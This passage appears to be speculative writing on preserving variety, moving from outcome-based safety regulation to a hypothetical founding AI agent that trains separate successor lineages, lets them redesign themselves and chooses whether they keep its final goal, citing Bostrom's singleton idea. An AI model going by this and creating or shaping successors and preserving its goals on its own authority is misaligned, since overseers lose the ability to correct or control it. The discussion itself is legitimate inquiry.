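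Shared safety rules preserve more variety when they limit dangerous results instead of prescribing methods. A ban on releasing untested germs, for example, allows many more ways to make a vaccine than a rule requiring one approved process. Hanson blames strong regulation for greatly increasing the cost of nuclear power and holding back its development. Regulators could reduce the risk of holding back a technology by letting teams propose other ways to meet the same safety limit.

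The closest substitute for outside rivals would be several lineages that the agent deliberately keeps separate. It could train successors on different data, give them different working standards and let each redesign itself independently. They could publish results at fixed intervals, so that they learn from one another without all adopting the first promising idea. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies for a similar reason. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson expects better methods of government to make some places much better adapted and others much worse. He expects the transition to be painful but the long-run result to be good. That result depends on having several places, because if a single government had a bad goal, there would be no other to replace it.

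The founding agent would still choose how the lineages differed, and it couldn't deliberately vary an assumption it had never noticed. It would also have to bind itself not to interfere with lineages whose conclusions it disliked. Lineages that shared a final goal would be unlikely to challenge that goal, but lineages with different final goals might hide results, race or fight, as separate powers do now. An agent that feared conflict more than error would probably vary methods and working standards but keep the final goal the same.
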